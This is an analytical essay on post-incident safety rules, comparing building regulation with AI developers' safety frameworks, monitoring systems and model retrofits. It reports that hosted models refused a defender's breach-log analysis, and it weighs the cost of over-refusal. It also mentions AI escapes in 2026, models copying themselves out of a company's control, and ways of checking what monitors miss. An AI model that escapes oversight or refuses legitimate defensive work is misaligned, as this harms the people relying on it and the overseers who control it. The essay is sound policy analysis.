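The higher threshold makes a large difference if some outsiders are less independent than they seem. Suppose each of the six has a 20 per cent chance of siding with the company whatever the evidence, and otherwise votes against an unsupported loosening. The chance that at least two side with the company is about 34 per cent, but the chance that at least four do is under 2 per cent. These figures hold only if the members' loyalties are independent. If the same donor funds four of them, the protection is much weaker, so members should disclose their funding as well as their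 employers.

Members should recuse themselves if they worked on the model or safeguard that failed, or if their pay depends on the release under discussion. Outside members should also do so if they have done paid work for the developer or a competitor in the past two years. Company staff usually own shares, and excluding all shareholders could leave their seats empty, so the committee instead limits them to three seats. A substitute from the same group should replace any recused member to preserve the balance of votes. Recused members could still give evidence, because the engineer who built a failed safeguard may understand it best.

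The committee needs the investigators' full report and the testers' unedited results. The company could submit estimates of what a rule would cost and whether its engineers could implement it, and the committee would have to answer each objection before voting. Members would need enough computing power or outside help to check the important figures themselves.

The board would keep its legal responsibility for the company and could refuse a change, but it should have to refuse within 30 days and give written reasons. The same deadline applies to recommendations from outsiders. If staff need protection sooner, they can use an interim rule while the committee deliberates.

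Independent experts may be hard to find. Many people who understand frontier models work for a developer, used to work for one or hope to. Barring members from joining the company for two years after they leave the committee would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but would put off some good candidates. The committee could fill some seats with specialists in aviation, medicine or fire investigation, who know how safety systems fail and have less to gain from an AI company. It could also give them their own technical staff.

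The voting rules would also make a bad restriction easier to adopt than to remove, since five votes could impose it but loosening it would take seven. A restriction that passes with fewer than seven votes should therefore expire after a year unless the committee votes for it again.

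## Keeping new rules in proportion to the risk

Some rules adopted after disasters have been overcorrections, meaning that they cost more than the reduction in risk was worth or created a larger risk elsewhere. Critics of regulation often argue that disasters lead to such rules because legislators act while the public is frightened and few people want to oppose a safety measure. But other strict rules have produced benefits worth several times their cost, and in several disputed cases most of the cost came from how officials or lenders applied the rule.

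### Florida's building code after Hurricane Andrew

Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992. It destroyed 25,000 homes, damaged about 100,000 more and put 11 insurance companies out of business, according to The Journalist's Resource. It also revealed that builders had been using inadequate methods for decades. Florida responded in 2001 with one of the country's strictest building codes, which applied to all new homes statewide.

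Simmons, Czajkowski and Done (2018), in *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code*, used ten years of insurance payments to estimate that the code reduced windstorm losses by up to 72 per cent. Each extra dollar of building cost saved $6 in losses, and the code paid for itself in about eight years. Strict local enforcement reduced losses further, though by much less than the code did.

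The 72 per cent figure is the top of the range, and the decade included the severe hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005. But insurance payments leave out deaths, uninsured damage and the months families spend in temporary housing. With a ratio of six to one, the code would probably still look worthwhile if the true saving were half as large.

It helped that hurricanes hit Florida often enough for researchers to measure the benefit, and that builders could strengthen a new house more cheaply than an existing one. The payback period also suited houses better than AI models. If savings arrive evenly, a rule that pays for itself in eight years takes 48 years to return six times its cost. A safeguard for a single AI model may have only a year or two to pay off, unless the developer can reuse it for the next model.

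### Flat sales after the Grenfell Tower fire

Eighteen months after the Grenfell Tower fire, in December 2018, the British government published guidance telling owners of high-rise blocks to check their external walls and remove unsafe materials. The guidance was not legally binding, but many lenders refused mortgages on flats until the building's owner had followed it.

*The anatomy of a shock to residential real estate* (Moktan, Guin and Clarke, 2025), a Bank of England working paper, compared flats with other homes before and after both the fire and the guidance. By early 2020, flat prices had fallen by 5 to 6 per cent relative to other homes, or roughly £15,000 to £18,000 on an average flat. The data did not show which blocks had dangerous cladding, so the average includes many unaffected flats and understates the loss on affected ones.

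The number of new mortgages on flats, by contrast, did not change significantly after the fire, but after the guidance it fell by 30 to 40 per cent in London and 10 to 20 per cent elsewhere. It fell most among first-time buyers in London, by close to 50 per cent. Small lenders cut back more than the four largest. Rents on flats did not fall, which suggests that people were still willing to live in them.

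The timing suggests that the guidance, and lenders' response to it, caused the fall in mortgages. The guidance may still have been right, since lenders had learned of a real danger and of repair bills that could reduce a flat's value. Prices had also started falling before the guidance appeared, so the guidance cannot explain the whole fall in prices.

Lenders and surveyors developed the EWS1 form, on which an expert records whether a block's external walls need repairs, and recommended it only for blocks at least 18 metres tall. A month after its launch, the government revised its guidance to advise owners to remove dangerous cladding from blocks of any height, according to *Homeowners face sales falling through and zero valuations* (2020) by the consumer group Which?. Lenders could then justify asking for the form on thousands of lower buildings. One Which? member asked two large lenders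 about the same flat, and only one wanted the form.

Some lenders also asked for the EWS1 form on buildings with no cladding. The government and RICS, the surveyors' professional body, agreed that these buildings did not need one. The UK government's *Government steps in to help homeowners caught up in EWS1 process* said this would help up to 450,000 flat owners. In July 2021, expert advisers found no systemic fire risk in blocks under 18 metres, and the government said lenders should not ask for the form on those blocks.

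The table shows how often major lenders required a form, or their own equivalent, when valuing a flat. The 2021 figures come from DLUHC's *EWS1 (or equivalent) lender data on mortgage valuations for flats* (2022) and the 2024 figures from MHCLG's *EWS1 or equivalent Lender Data on Mortgage Valuations for flats* (2025). (The two names belong to the same housing ministry.)

| Height of building | April–September 2021 | October–December 2024 |
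|---|---|---|
| Low-rise, up to three or four storeys | 2% | 2% |
| Mid-rise, up to six storeys | 20% | 25% |
| Seven storeys or more | 52% | 47% |
| All flats | 8% | 9% |

By 2021, lenders therefore rarely required the form for the lowest blocks, but the figures begin after RICS published criteria for using it, so they may miss the worst period. More than three years after the government's announcement, lenders still required a form for a quarter of mid-rise flats, counting those in blocks that already had one. The figures also leave out owners who never found a buyer, and MHCLG stopped publishing them because they showed little about whether leaseholders could get mortgages.

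Lenders applied the form too widely, but the government's guidance gave them a reason to. Inside Housing's *Banks will not change EWS1 policies until official guidance is revoked* reported that banks were waiting for the government to withdraw the guidance that its ministers had just contradicted. A press announcement gives a bank little protection if a building later needs expensive repairs. An AI developer that narrows a safeguard should likewise change the written rule, because staff and customers may otherwise keep following the old one.

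Leaseholders faced possible repair bills of tens of thousands of pounds, according to the University of Sheffield's *Mental health research highlights devastating impact on leaseholders affected by cladding scandal*. Inspectors found missing fire breaks, flammable insulation and substandard fire doors as well as cladding. Most of this cost came from defects that predated the new rules, so counting it as a cost of those rules would be misleading. But the inspections made the bills fall due within a few years, often for people who had not caused the defects.

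### Approval delays at the Building Safety Regulator

The Building Safety Act 2022 created the Building Safety Regulator, which must approve work on high-rise residential buildings before it starts. By law, the regulator should decide within 12 weeks for a new building and eight weeks for an existing one. In August 2025, the median approval for a new building took 43 weeks, and the regulator approved 39 per cent of applications, according to Housing Today (2026). Andy Roe, who chaired the regulator's shadow board, said the process was "designed in good faith" but "does not work", according to Hansard (2025).

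A House of Lords committee examined the delays. Its chair, Baroness Taylor, told the Lords in June 2026 that the regulator had been right to stop developers from changing critical features after construction began, but had "overcorrected" by requiring too much of the design in advance. She said the regulator had also failed to explain what a good application should contain, according to Westminster Brief's *The Building Safety Regulator* (2026). FIA's *Building Safety Regulator Delays “unacceptable” Asserts House of Lords Committee* (2025) reported that the regulator's scarce specialists had to give full scrutiny to small jobs such as refitting a bathroom.

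The regulator replied that the building regulations had not changed, only the way officials checked compliance. Some applicants could not show how they had designed their buildings to avoid collapse. Other applicants' own computer models showed smoke going into the fire exits instead of out of the building. Parliament had set up the regulator to reject such plans.

The Building Safety Regulator's performance has since improved, according to its *Building control approval application data* (2026). In the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026, it approved 95 per cent of applications for new buildings and conversions, with a median time of 20 weeks. Approvals of repairs to external walls took a median of 32 weeks, four times the legal limit, partly because staff were clearing old cases. The published figures do not show whether the approval rate rose because applications improved, guidance became clearer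 or scrutiny became lighter.

The slow repairs are the clearest case of a safety rule creating the kind of risk it was meant to remove. The repairs approved in those 12 weeks covered 9,956 homes. If each home waited 24 weeks longer than the law allows, the delays add up to about 4,600 extra home-years in buildings awaiting repair. Not all of that time was wasted, because some of it went on correcting poor designs. Most of the fault lay in enforcement, since the regulator began with too few specialists and unclear instructions, but the decision to include bathrooms was a fault in the rule itself.

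A similar queue could form at an AI developer that requires a senior committee to approve every change to a safeguard. A fix for a known weakness would wait behind routine changes while the model kept running without it. The developer could set a shorter deadline for fixes that only add protection and let one qualified reviewer approve them.

### The second staircase

England now requires new residential buildings over 18 metres to have two separate staircases, a rule that City AM's *Building Safety Regulator delays ‘unacceptable’, say peers* calls controversial. Grenfell Tower had only one. A second staircase gives residents another way out if smoke fills the first, and lets firefighters climb one while residents descend the other.

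The main objection to requiring a second staircase is that it takes up space on every floor. A staircase and lobby of 25 square metres, for example, would take up 5 per cent of a 500-square-metre floor but 10 per cent of a 250-square-metre floor. Buildings on small sites therefore lose the largest share of their space, and developers may decide not to build some of them. If the people who would have lived there stay in older blocks with one staircase and no sprinklers, the rule could increase their risk even though it makes each new building safer.

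If this rule is excessive, the rule itself is at fault, because neither lenders nor slow officials add the space. A single height threshold applies the same requirement to a small seven-storey block and a 40-storey tower. American codes adopted a requirement for an extra stairway after the World Trade Center attacks, which provoked a similar argument about cost. But that requirement applies only above 128 metres, and the stairway is in addition to the two that tall buildings already have.

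It will be many years before there have been enough fires in two-staircase buildings to repeat the Florida calculation. Meanwhile, it would be fairer to compare a second staircase with the best alternative at the same price, such as sprinklers and better smoke control around a single staircase.

### Florida's condominium laws

In May 2022, less than a year after Champlain Towers South collapsed in Surfside, Florida's legislature unanimously passed a condominium safety law. Buildings of three or more storeys must have a structural inspection when they are 30 years old and every ten years after that. Owners' associations must also save enough for major repairs. The law affects about 1.5 million condominiums, according to New America's *A Year After the Surfside Collapse, Florida’s Condo Safety Act Impacts Housing*.

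Many condominium associations had saved too little. Champlain Towers South had about $706,000 in reserve in January 2021 and was significantly underfunded, according to the University of Florida. Its owners had until 1 July 2021 to choose how to pay for their assessment, and the building collapsed on 24 June.

The new requirements made decades of postponed costs due at once. Building Design+Construction's *Florida condo market roiled* reports that some owners received six-figure bills, and that some of those who could not pay sold for over 40 per cent less than they had paid. Rising insurance costs added to the pressure, according to the Atlanta Fed's *From Sunny Skies to a Cloudy Outlook for South Florida's Condo Market* (2025). HousingWire's *New condo regulation weighed by Florida real estate leaders* reports that the collapse had no noticeable effect on home listing prices, but that comparison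 covers asking prices for homes in general, so it could easily miss a fall in the price of old condominiums.

In 2024 and 2025, officials reported 8,736 completed first-stage inspections and 1,575 of the more detailed second stage, according to *Milestone Inspection Reporting Data 2024 and 2025* (2026) by OPPAGA, the legislature's research office. They identified 54 buildings as unsafe or uninhabitable, about one for every 160 first-stage inspections. Nobody knows how many of these would have collapsed. The collapse that led to the inspection requirement killed 98 people.

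In 2025, the legislature loosened the law without a single vote against. Governor Ron DeSantis called the earlier reforms "well intentioned" but worried that people could not afford to stay in their homes, Florida Realtors (2025) reported. The Florida Senate's *2025 Summary of Legislation Passed* (2025) lists the main changes:

- Associations gained another year, until the end of 2025, to complete the study that sets their reserves.
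- After an inspection, owners may vote to pause or reduce reserve payments for up to two annual budgets while they pay for repairs.
- Associations may use loans to fund reserves if a majority of owners agrees.
- The minimum cost at which an item needs its own reserve rose from $10,000 to $25,000.

Lawmakers also made some of the rules stricter. Counties must require repairs to begin within a year of a second-stage inspection report, and inspectors must disclose whether they intend to bid for the repair work. The same law required the collection of the inspection data that OPPAGA later published.

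The inspection requirement looks justified. The main fault was the timetable for reserves, which made one set of owners pay within a few years for what earlier owners had put off. Insurers added to the burden but did not create the shortfall. The 2025 changes were mostly a reasonable correction, because they delayed saving for future repairs while setting a deadline for urgent ones. The pause in reserve payments is the riskiest change, since associations that saved too little before may do so again.

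### A hypothetical break-even calculation for AI monitoring

Suppose that a developer considers a monitoring system that would add $200 million a year to its costs, and that a serious incident would cost $2 billion. Monitoring breaks even if the losses it prevents, on average, equal its cost:

required cut in the yearly chance of an incident = yearly cost of monitoring / cost of one incident

On these figures, monitoring breaks even if it lowers the annual chance by 0.2/2, or ten percentage points. If the chance was 15 per cent a year, monitoring would have to bring it down to 5 per cent. If it was only 8 per cent, even perfect monitoring would not break even.

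A larger loss changes the answer dramatically.

| Cost of one incident | Required cut in the yearly chance |
|---|---|
| $2 billion | 10 percentage points |
| $20 billion | 1 percentage point |
| $200 billion | 0.1 percentage points |
| $2 trillion | 0.01 percentage points |

The third row is closest to what OpenAI's framework calls severe harm, the kind of event that safety frameworks are meant to prevent. A developer should include both ordinary and catastrophic incidents in its calculation. Suppose monitoring cuts the chance of a $2 billion incident from 12 to 6 per cent, which saves an average of $120 million a year. It also cuts the chance of a $200 billion catastrophe from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent, which saves another $100 million. The total of $220 million just exceeds the cost of monitoring, but the $120 million saved on ordinary incidents would not cover it alone.

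The result depends on the estimated reduction in the risk of catastrophe, which is also the hardest figure to check. Nobody can observe a fall from one catastrophe in 1,000 years to one in 2,000. If the true reduction were half as large, the total benefit would be $170 million and the conclusion would reverse. With a large enough assumed loss, almost any safeguard would pass a cost-benefit test, including two that conflict with each other.

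A developer can partly avoid this problem by comparing versions of the same safeguard. Suppose full monitoring costs $200 million and reduces the chance of the $2 billion incident by 12 percentage points, a benefit of $240 million. Monitoring only the riskiest half of the workloads costs $100 million and reduces the chance by 10 points, a benefit of $200 million. Full monitoring passes the break-even test, but its second $100 million adds only $40 million of benefit. To justify that extra spending, the developer would need a specific reason to think the less risky half could cause a catastrophe.

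The calculation should use the total loss, whoever suffers it. If the developer expects to pay only $400 million of the $2 billion loss, monitoring breaks even for the developer only if it cuts the chance of that loss by 50 percentage points. An executive could then honestly report that a safeguard is uneconomic for the company, even when it would save everyone else far more than it costs.

A break-even calculation has to put a price on deaths or leave them out. Some losses are also irreversible, and an acceptable average over many years does not help a company or hospital that has already failed. The benefits of monitoring are hard to price too, since its records help investigators explain incidents and may reveal near misses. Safeguards also have hidden drawbacks, including delayed research and blocked useful work. A break-even figure is best used to show which assumptions matter, alongside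 a separate limit on the catastrophic risk that the developer will accept, however large the expected benefit.

### When a safeguard blocks the defenders

Hugging Face encountered one of those hidden drawbacks during the July 2026 breach, when it wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents. It first sent the log to leading models hosted by other companies. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

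Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the attack data and stolen credentials never left the company. Hugging Face did not say how much the refusals had delayed it, so the episode doesn't show that the refusals made the breach worse. A hospital or small business without suitable hardware might not have had this option.

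The company said that no usage policy restrained the attacker, but that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models. This is sensible, because the same commands could help someone carry out an attack, and a provider that accepted every user's claim to be a defender would have almost no safeguard.

Suppose that 1,000 people submit attack code in a month and that 50 of them are attackers. A filter that refuses them all turns away 950 legitimate users. If 30 of the attackers move to an unrestricted model, the filter stops only 20, so it blocks about 48 legitimate users for each attack it prevents. That could still be worthwhile if one attack would shut down a power grid, but not if most of the attacks were trivial.

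The remedy is to give the filter better information. A provider could verify security teams before an emergency and let them submit attack logs under their own names, with records that the provider can audit. It could also treat a request to explain commands already run differently from a request to write new ones. Some attackers would pose as defenders, so verified accounts would need monitoring too. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own computers before an incident.

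### Tests for overcorrection

The cases above suggest five questions to ask about a rule introduced after an incident. A developer should start collecting the measurements needed to answer them when the rule takes effect, because the data may be impossible to reconstruct later.

| Question | Example from building safety | What an AI developer can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule cover things that lack the hazard? | Wall forms for buildings without cladding | Share of blocked requests that reviewers consider harmless |
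| Does it delay repairs? | A median of 32 weeks to approve work on external walls | Days that a safety fix waits for approval |
| Does it push people towards something less safe? | Residents who stay in older blocks | Share of refused users who move to a model with weaker safeguards |
| Would a cheaper version remove nearly as much risk? | Full scrutiny of bathroom refits | Serious events that only the full version catches |
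| Could a longer timetable cut the cost without leaving an urgent danger? | Florida's reserve payments | Cost under a later deadline, and the risk in the meantime |

Complaints about cost are a reason to ask these questions but aren't enough to answer them. In both England and Florida, much of the money went to fixing defects that existed before the rule. Similarly, if new monitoring reveals that a developer's test environments are insecure, the cost of securing them is a cost of the old design, and the developer should record it separately from the cost of the monitoring.

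A period without incidents is poor evidence for loosening a rule, because the rule may be the reason there were none. Nor does it prove that the rule works, so the developer has to find out what would have happened without it.

### A review that can go either way

When a developer adopts a rule, it should also schedule a first review, perhaps six months later, and further reviews every year and whenever a much more capable model arrives. Unlike an interim rule with an expiry date, a permanent rule would stay in force if its review ran late. The reviewer would have to recommend keeping, loosening or tightening the rule and publish the reasons.

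For monitoring, the developer can test a lighter version without putting anyone at risk by leaving the full system running and replaying six months of logs through the lighter one. Suppose the full system caught 40 serious events and the lighter one would have caught 38 of them. The reviewer then examines the two it missed. If either could have led to a catastrophe, the saving is probably not worth the risk.

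Even if the cheaper system caught all 40, its true miss rate could still be about 7 per cent, because the sample is so small. The developer could enlarge the sample with simulated incidents, as long as they include kinds of behaviour that are new to both systems.

The replay can justify loosening the rule, but it cannot reveal events that both systems missed. Staff should therefore also read a random sample of runs that raised no alarm. If they find serious misconduct in three of 500 such runs, and the developer carries out 100,000 runs in six months, the full system may be missing about 600 cases in that period. Reviewers should then tighten the rule, even if it is already burdensome.

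If the evidence favours loosening the rule, the developer can begin with the lowest-risk workloads and keep the full system ready. It should state beforehand which event would bring the old rule back, and let the safety staff on duty restore it the same day. Loosening the rule would still take seven votes on the nine-member committee proposed earlier, but the outside members could judge replay results instead of relying on the company's assurance that the rule is too burdensome.

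## Publishing the change, applying it to existing systems and checking that it was done

After approving a change to its safety framework, a developer still has to tell outsiders what changed, apply the new rule to existing models and check that staff have carried it out.

Readers need the old text of a framework to tell whether a revised clause is stricter than the one it replaced. They also need the reason for the change, and the event or evidence behind it, to tell whether the developer found a mistake in the old clause or simply found it inconvenient.

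### Commitments that weakened without explanation

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework could score from 0 per cent (no mention) to 100 per cent (the highest possible standard) on each criterion, and a firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may" act. Two researchers split the first round of scoring, and two others reviewed every score.

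Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, for a version of its policy it has since replaced. OpenAI scored 33 per cent and Cohere scored lowest, at 8. The median was 18 per cent. A framework that copied the best clause on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so most companies could improve a lot by adopting one another's clauses. The gap between the median and the combined best clauses was widest in governance, where the median was 20 per cent and the best clauses together would score 75.

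These scores measure what companies promise in one document, not what they do. xAI, for example, had promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the usual report on testing. The scores also involve judgement, and most of the researchers worked for SaferAI, an organisation that had helped the third-placed company, G42, write its framework. Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and the changes in wording are the more useful finding here because anyone can check them.

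| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI (February and August 2025) | Outside experts would test its safeguards | It "may" give outside experts unredacted documents |
| xAI | It would notify law enforcement "immediately" | It "may notify" law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind (versions 2.0 and 3.0) | A safety case "will be updated" through testing and new threat analysis | A safety case "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
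| Google DeepMind | AI research speeds up substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | AI research speeds up substantially from "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | Monitoring uses evidence such as actual and attempted misuse | "Post-market monitoring", with no list of evidence |

The last change matters most for learning from incidents, because attempted misuse that a safeguard stops is a near miss. Google DeepMind removed the explicit instruction to use such attempts, though it may still use them in practice. The company may also have had a good reason to drop the figure for faster research, since Anthropic has had to revise its own version of that test twice. But Anthropic published its reasons, whereas Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind.

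Developers now also have a legal reason to prefer vague wording. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that replaces "will" with "may" in its framework reduces its risk of a fine without changing what its staff do.

### Anthropic's published revisions

Anthropic keeps all nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy online, with dated notes on the changes. For five of the eight revisions, it also provides a redline, a copy with the changes marked. The three without one include the rewrites of October 2024 and February 2026, which changed the policy the most. A redline of a complete rewrite might be unreadable, but a table could set each old commitment beside its replacement.

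| Version (2026) | Main changes | Reason in Anthropic's notes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, February | Separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry | A separate post gives the reasons at length |
| 3.2, April | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers | None |
| 3.3, May | Redefines the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | "To better track the threat model of concern" |
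| 3.4, July | At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Reports, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Some information is highly sensitive and the company is growing |
| 3.4, July | A Risk Report can stop at a date up to 30 days before publication | More thorough reports, without late additions at short notice |

No entry attributes a change to an incident. The reason given for the May change could apply to almost any new threshold, so readers need the redlined text to judge whether the rule became stricter.

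The July change to reporting dates can delay when incidents appear in a Risk Report. The report Anthropic published on 14 August covered events up to 15 July. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach six days after that cutoff. An incident at Anthropic on 16 July would not have had to appear until the next report, up to six months later. The policy requires an extra report when a new model is much more capable or poses much greater risks, but not specifically after an incident. Also requiring one after serious incidents and near misses would close this gap.

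The closest example of learning from a failure came in October 2024, when Anthropic listed four lapses under the first version of its policy. Besides the late evaluations described earlier, some tests lacked basic techniques for eliciting a model's full ability, and tests in one area were not designed to establish the required sixfold safety margin. Anthropic began to track the missing techniques but dropped the fixed margin because it could not measure such a margin reliably. Two of the four lapses therefore led to a looser rule. Each decision is defensible, and outsiders can debate them only because Anthropic disclosed the lapses alongside the changes.

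### Reasons for the February 2026 rewrite, and the objections

Anthropic described version 2.2 of its policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. Under the current version, the company promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead over its competitors but cannot yet make a strong case that it has contained the risk. The second is when all competitors with such models can make that case and Anthropic's protections fall short of theirs. It may still choose to pause at other times.

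Anthropic explained that its thresholds had been harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had also acted more slowly than it had hoped. Some of the safeguards it expected to need were beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND, for example, considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it decided that this would defeat their purpose.

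Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining the rewrite in public. That answers the charge of secrecy, but it doesn't address their objection that rules tied to what competitors do can lead to the "risk creep" described earlier. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all had such rules in some form.

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online critique of the 2024 rewrite, shows that readers can find unlisted changes by comparing the versions themselves. It notes that the first version covered "containment", which included the risk that a model might copy itself out of the company's control, while the second covered only "security". Anthropic did not include this in its list of the most notable changes. The critique concedes that the older rules did little about such escapes at the level then expected, and the current policy has a threshold for sabotage by AI systems. Even so, the removal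 of "containment" looks more important after the escapes of 2026 than it did at the time.

A developer could avoid most of these disputes by publishing the record suggested earlier, which traces each rule to the event or evidence behind it. The published version would also show the old and new wording and say whether the change makes the rule stricter, looser or only clearer. If the details would help an attacker, the developer could withhold them until it has fixed the weakness, while disclosing that it has withheld something, as Anthropic now does with its Risk Reports. Anthropic allows itself to publish a new version on the day it takes effect. For changes that are not urgent, 30 days' notice would let critics object while the developer can still respond.

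### Why new building rules usually spare old buildings

New building codes mostly apply to new construction and major alterations. Older buildings met the codes in force when they were built, and strengthening an occupied building usually costs more than designing a new one to be stronger. Lawmakers can instead wait for owners to replace old buildings, but this is slow. If owners replace 2 per cent of a city's buildings each year, about 55 per cent of the originals will still be standing after 30 years.

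After the Sylmar earthquake of 1971, California required new hospitals to be able to keep operating after an earthquake, but exempted existing ones. After the Northridge earthquake of 1994, lawmakers ordered existing hospitals to be retrofitted in two stages. By 2008, every hospital building had to be strong enough to stay standing in a major earthquake, and by 2030, every building had to be able to remain usable after one.

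The state later moved the first deadline to 2020 and gave some hospitals even longer. *Changes to Seismic Safety Law*, from California's hospital agency, HCAI, lists 17 laws passed between 2000 and 2024 that changed or supplemented the programme. The table shows four that granted more time.

| Year of law | Who could get more time | How much |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | City and county hospitals, and others in severe financial hardship | From 2013 to 2020, if they replaced the building |
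| 2011 | Hospitals assessed on the building's strength, local need and finances | Up to seven years |
| 2018 | Hospitals with a plan that met certain conditions | To July 2022 for a retrofit or replacement, or January 2025 for a rebuild |
| 2024 | Small, rural and distressed hospitals, for the 2030 deadline | Up to three years, then up to two more |

According to HCAI's *Policy Intent Notice 80*, the last extension could delay some work until 1 January 2035, more than 40 years after the Northridge earthquake. The California Hospital Association's *California's Hospital Seismic Standards* (2025) reports that all but a handful of hospital buildings had met the first seismic standard by 2025. But in 2024, 674 buildings at 251 hospitals still did not meet the second, according to KFF Health News' *California Hospitals Scramble on Earthquake Retrofits as State Limits Extensions*.

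The hospitals' main argument is cost. A 2019 RAND study, paid for by the California Hospital Association, estimated that meeting the second standard would cost between $34 billion and $143 billion, with an average of more than $92 million per building. The association warned that the law would force many hospitals to close. Unions replied that hospitals had had 30 years to prepare and that most could afford the work. In early 2024, the most profitable quarter of California's hospitals had a margin of 13 per cent, and the least profitable quarter had one of minus 5 per cent.

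Those figures support extra time for some hospitals but not all. Governor Gavin Newsom took this position in 2024, when he vetoed a bill that would have let every hospital apply for up to five more years and signed a narrower one. Hospitals that want the extension must submit a plan with milestones. HCAI lists the extensions by building in *Seismic Deadline Extensions Granted for California Hospitals*.

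The state's ultimate penalty was to close a hospital, which would harm the patients the law was meant to protect. Owners who expected another extension had less reason to start work. A 2006 law required hospitals to report their progress, but only by June 2009, after the original deadline had passed. A retrofit rule needs milestones from the beginning and a penalty that the regulator would be willing to use.

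### Applying a new rule to existing AI models

Each change to a framework should specify which existing systems it covers and by when they must comply. AI models usually leave service much sooner than buildings, so a developer can sensibly exempt existing models from a minor improvement and wait for them to be retired. After an incident, though, doing so could exempt the model that failed. The deadlines below are suggestions, and an interim rule can cover the most urgent risks in the meantime.

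| What already exists | What the developer can still change | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Running evaluations | Stop them and restart under the new rule | The same day |
| Internal research models | Network access, monitoring and who may use them | Seven days |
| Models that customers use on the developer's servers | Filters and monitoring first, then retraining if necessary | 30 days for filters and monitoring |
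| Released weights | Later downloads, plus updates and warnings that users may ignore | Before release |

Stopping an evaluation that is already running wastes computing power and may spoil the results, so staff will want to let it finish. OpenAI's staff let one continue after the June alert. If an evaluation has to continue, the owner of the new rule should approve the exception in writing and set an end date, but should not allow an exception if the evaluation has the same fault that caused the incident.

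Internal research models are easy to overlook when a developer applies a revised framework to existing systems. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover every model the company has released to the public, but cover an internal model only if its risks could significantly exceed those in an earlier report. This saves work on minor variants, but an older internal model can drop out of the reports while staff still use it, so a retrofit that relied on the reports could miss it. Before a retrofit, the developer needs a full inventory of copies, because it can easily miss one, as OpenAI did when it shut down its research model.

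**Models in public use.** Unlike a building owner, a developer can protect all its customers at once by adding a filter on its own servers. Retraining takes longer and may change the model's behaviour in ways that disrupt customers' products. Any deadline extension also has to be shorter than the model's remaining life. If the developer plans to retire a model in nine months, a 12-month extension would exempt it permanently. A published list of extensions, like California's, would make such exemptions easy to spot.

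A developer cannot recall model weights once it has released them. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 95 per cent of them install a safer version, the other 500 still have the old one, and they probably include anyone who wanted to misuse it. The developer can remove the original from its own site, but other people may already have passed on copies.

A developer should therefore decide whether to release weights on the assumption that it can never add another safeguard. It should also postpone the release while investigators are working on an incident that might have the same cause. A delay is a drawback for defenders such as Hugging Face, who also rely on downloadable models, but it is only temporary, and the developer can't recall the weights after releasing them.

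### How the NTSB closes a recommendation

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States and has issued more than 15,800 recommendations since 1967. It cannot force anyone to follow them, so it keeps a public record of how each recipient responded. The table lists the main categories in NTSB's *Status Explanation*.

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
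| Open, acceptable response | The recipient has a plan that would comply once it is complete |
| Open, unacceptable response | The recipient disagrees or is too slow, and the Board wants it to reconsider |
| Closed, acceptable action | The recipient has done what the Board recommended |
| Closed, acceptable alternate action | The recipient has achieved the same aim another way |
| Closed, reconsidered | The Board accepts the recipient's reasons for refusing, for example that the change would create other problems |
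| Closed, unacceptable action | The recipient still refuses, and the Board sees no point in arguing further |
| Closed, superseded | A newer recommendation includes what this one asked for |

Under these rules, the Board never closes a recommendation on the basis of a promise. OpenAI's protocol for misaligned behaviour was still largely a plan in August, so it would have counted as open with an acceptable response. The Board, not the recipient, decides whether the action is good enough. Refusals also stay on the record. After the Lakanal House fire, there was confusion over whether the government had accepted the recommendation on external walls. A public status assigned by the coroner would have exposed that confusion.

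The NTSB (2019) announced that it had closed eight recommendations. Recipients had taken acceptable action on four, done more than the Board asked on one, found an acceptable alternative for one and taken unacceptable action on one. The Board had replaced the eighth with a newer recommendation, which was still open. A tracker that recorded only "done" or "not done" would have hidden most of these differences.

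In 2025, the NTSB closed 67 recommendations as acceptable and nine as unacceptable, according to its *Safety Recommendations*. That is an 88 per cent success rate, but it excludes recommendations that are still open, and recipients may take longest over the hardest ones. A developer that publishes a closure rate should also publish the number of open items and the age of the oldest.

### Tracking the Grenfell recommendations

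By September 2026, the British government had completed 30 of the 61 Grenfell Tower Inquiry recommendations it tracks, and it expected to finish the rest by the end of 2029, according to its *Progress report September 2026* (2026). Progress was slowest on recommendations about the construction industry, with nine of 28 complete, partly because some of the remaining work needs new laws.

Each entry gives the recommendation, the government's commitment, what it has done so far, and the responsible department and official. The government also publishes a timeline of milestones and a searchable dashboard, the *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 recommendations* (2025), which shows whether it accepted each recommendation in full or only in principle. This is a large improvement on how it handled the Lakanal House recommendations.

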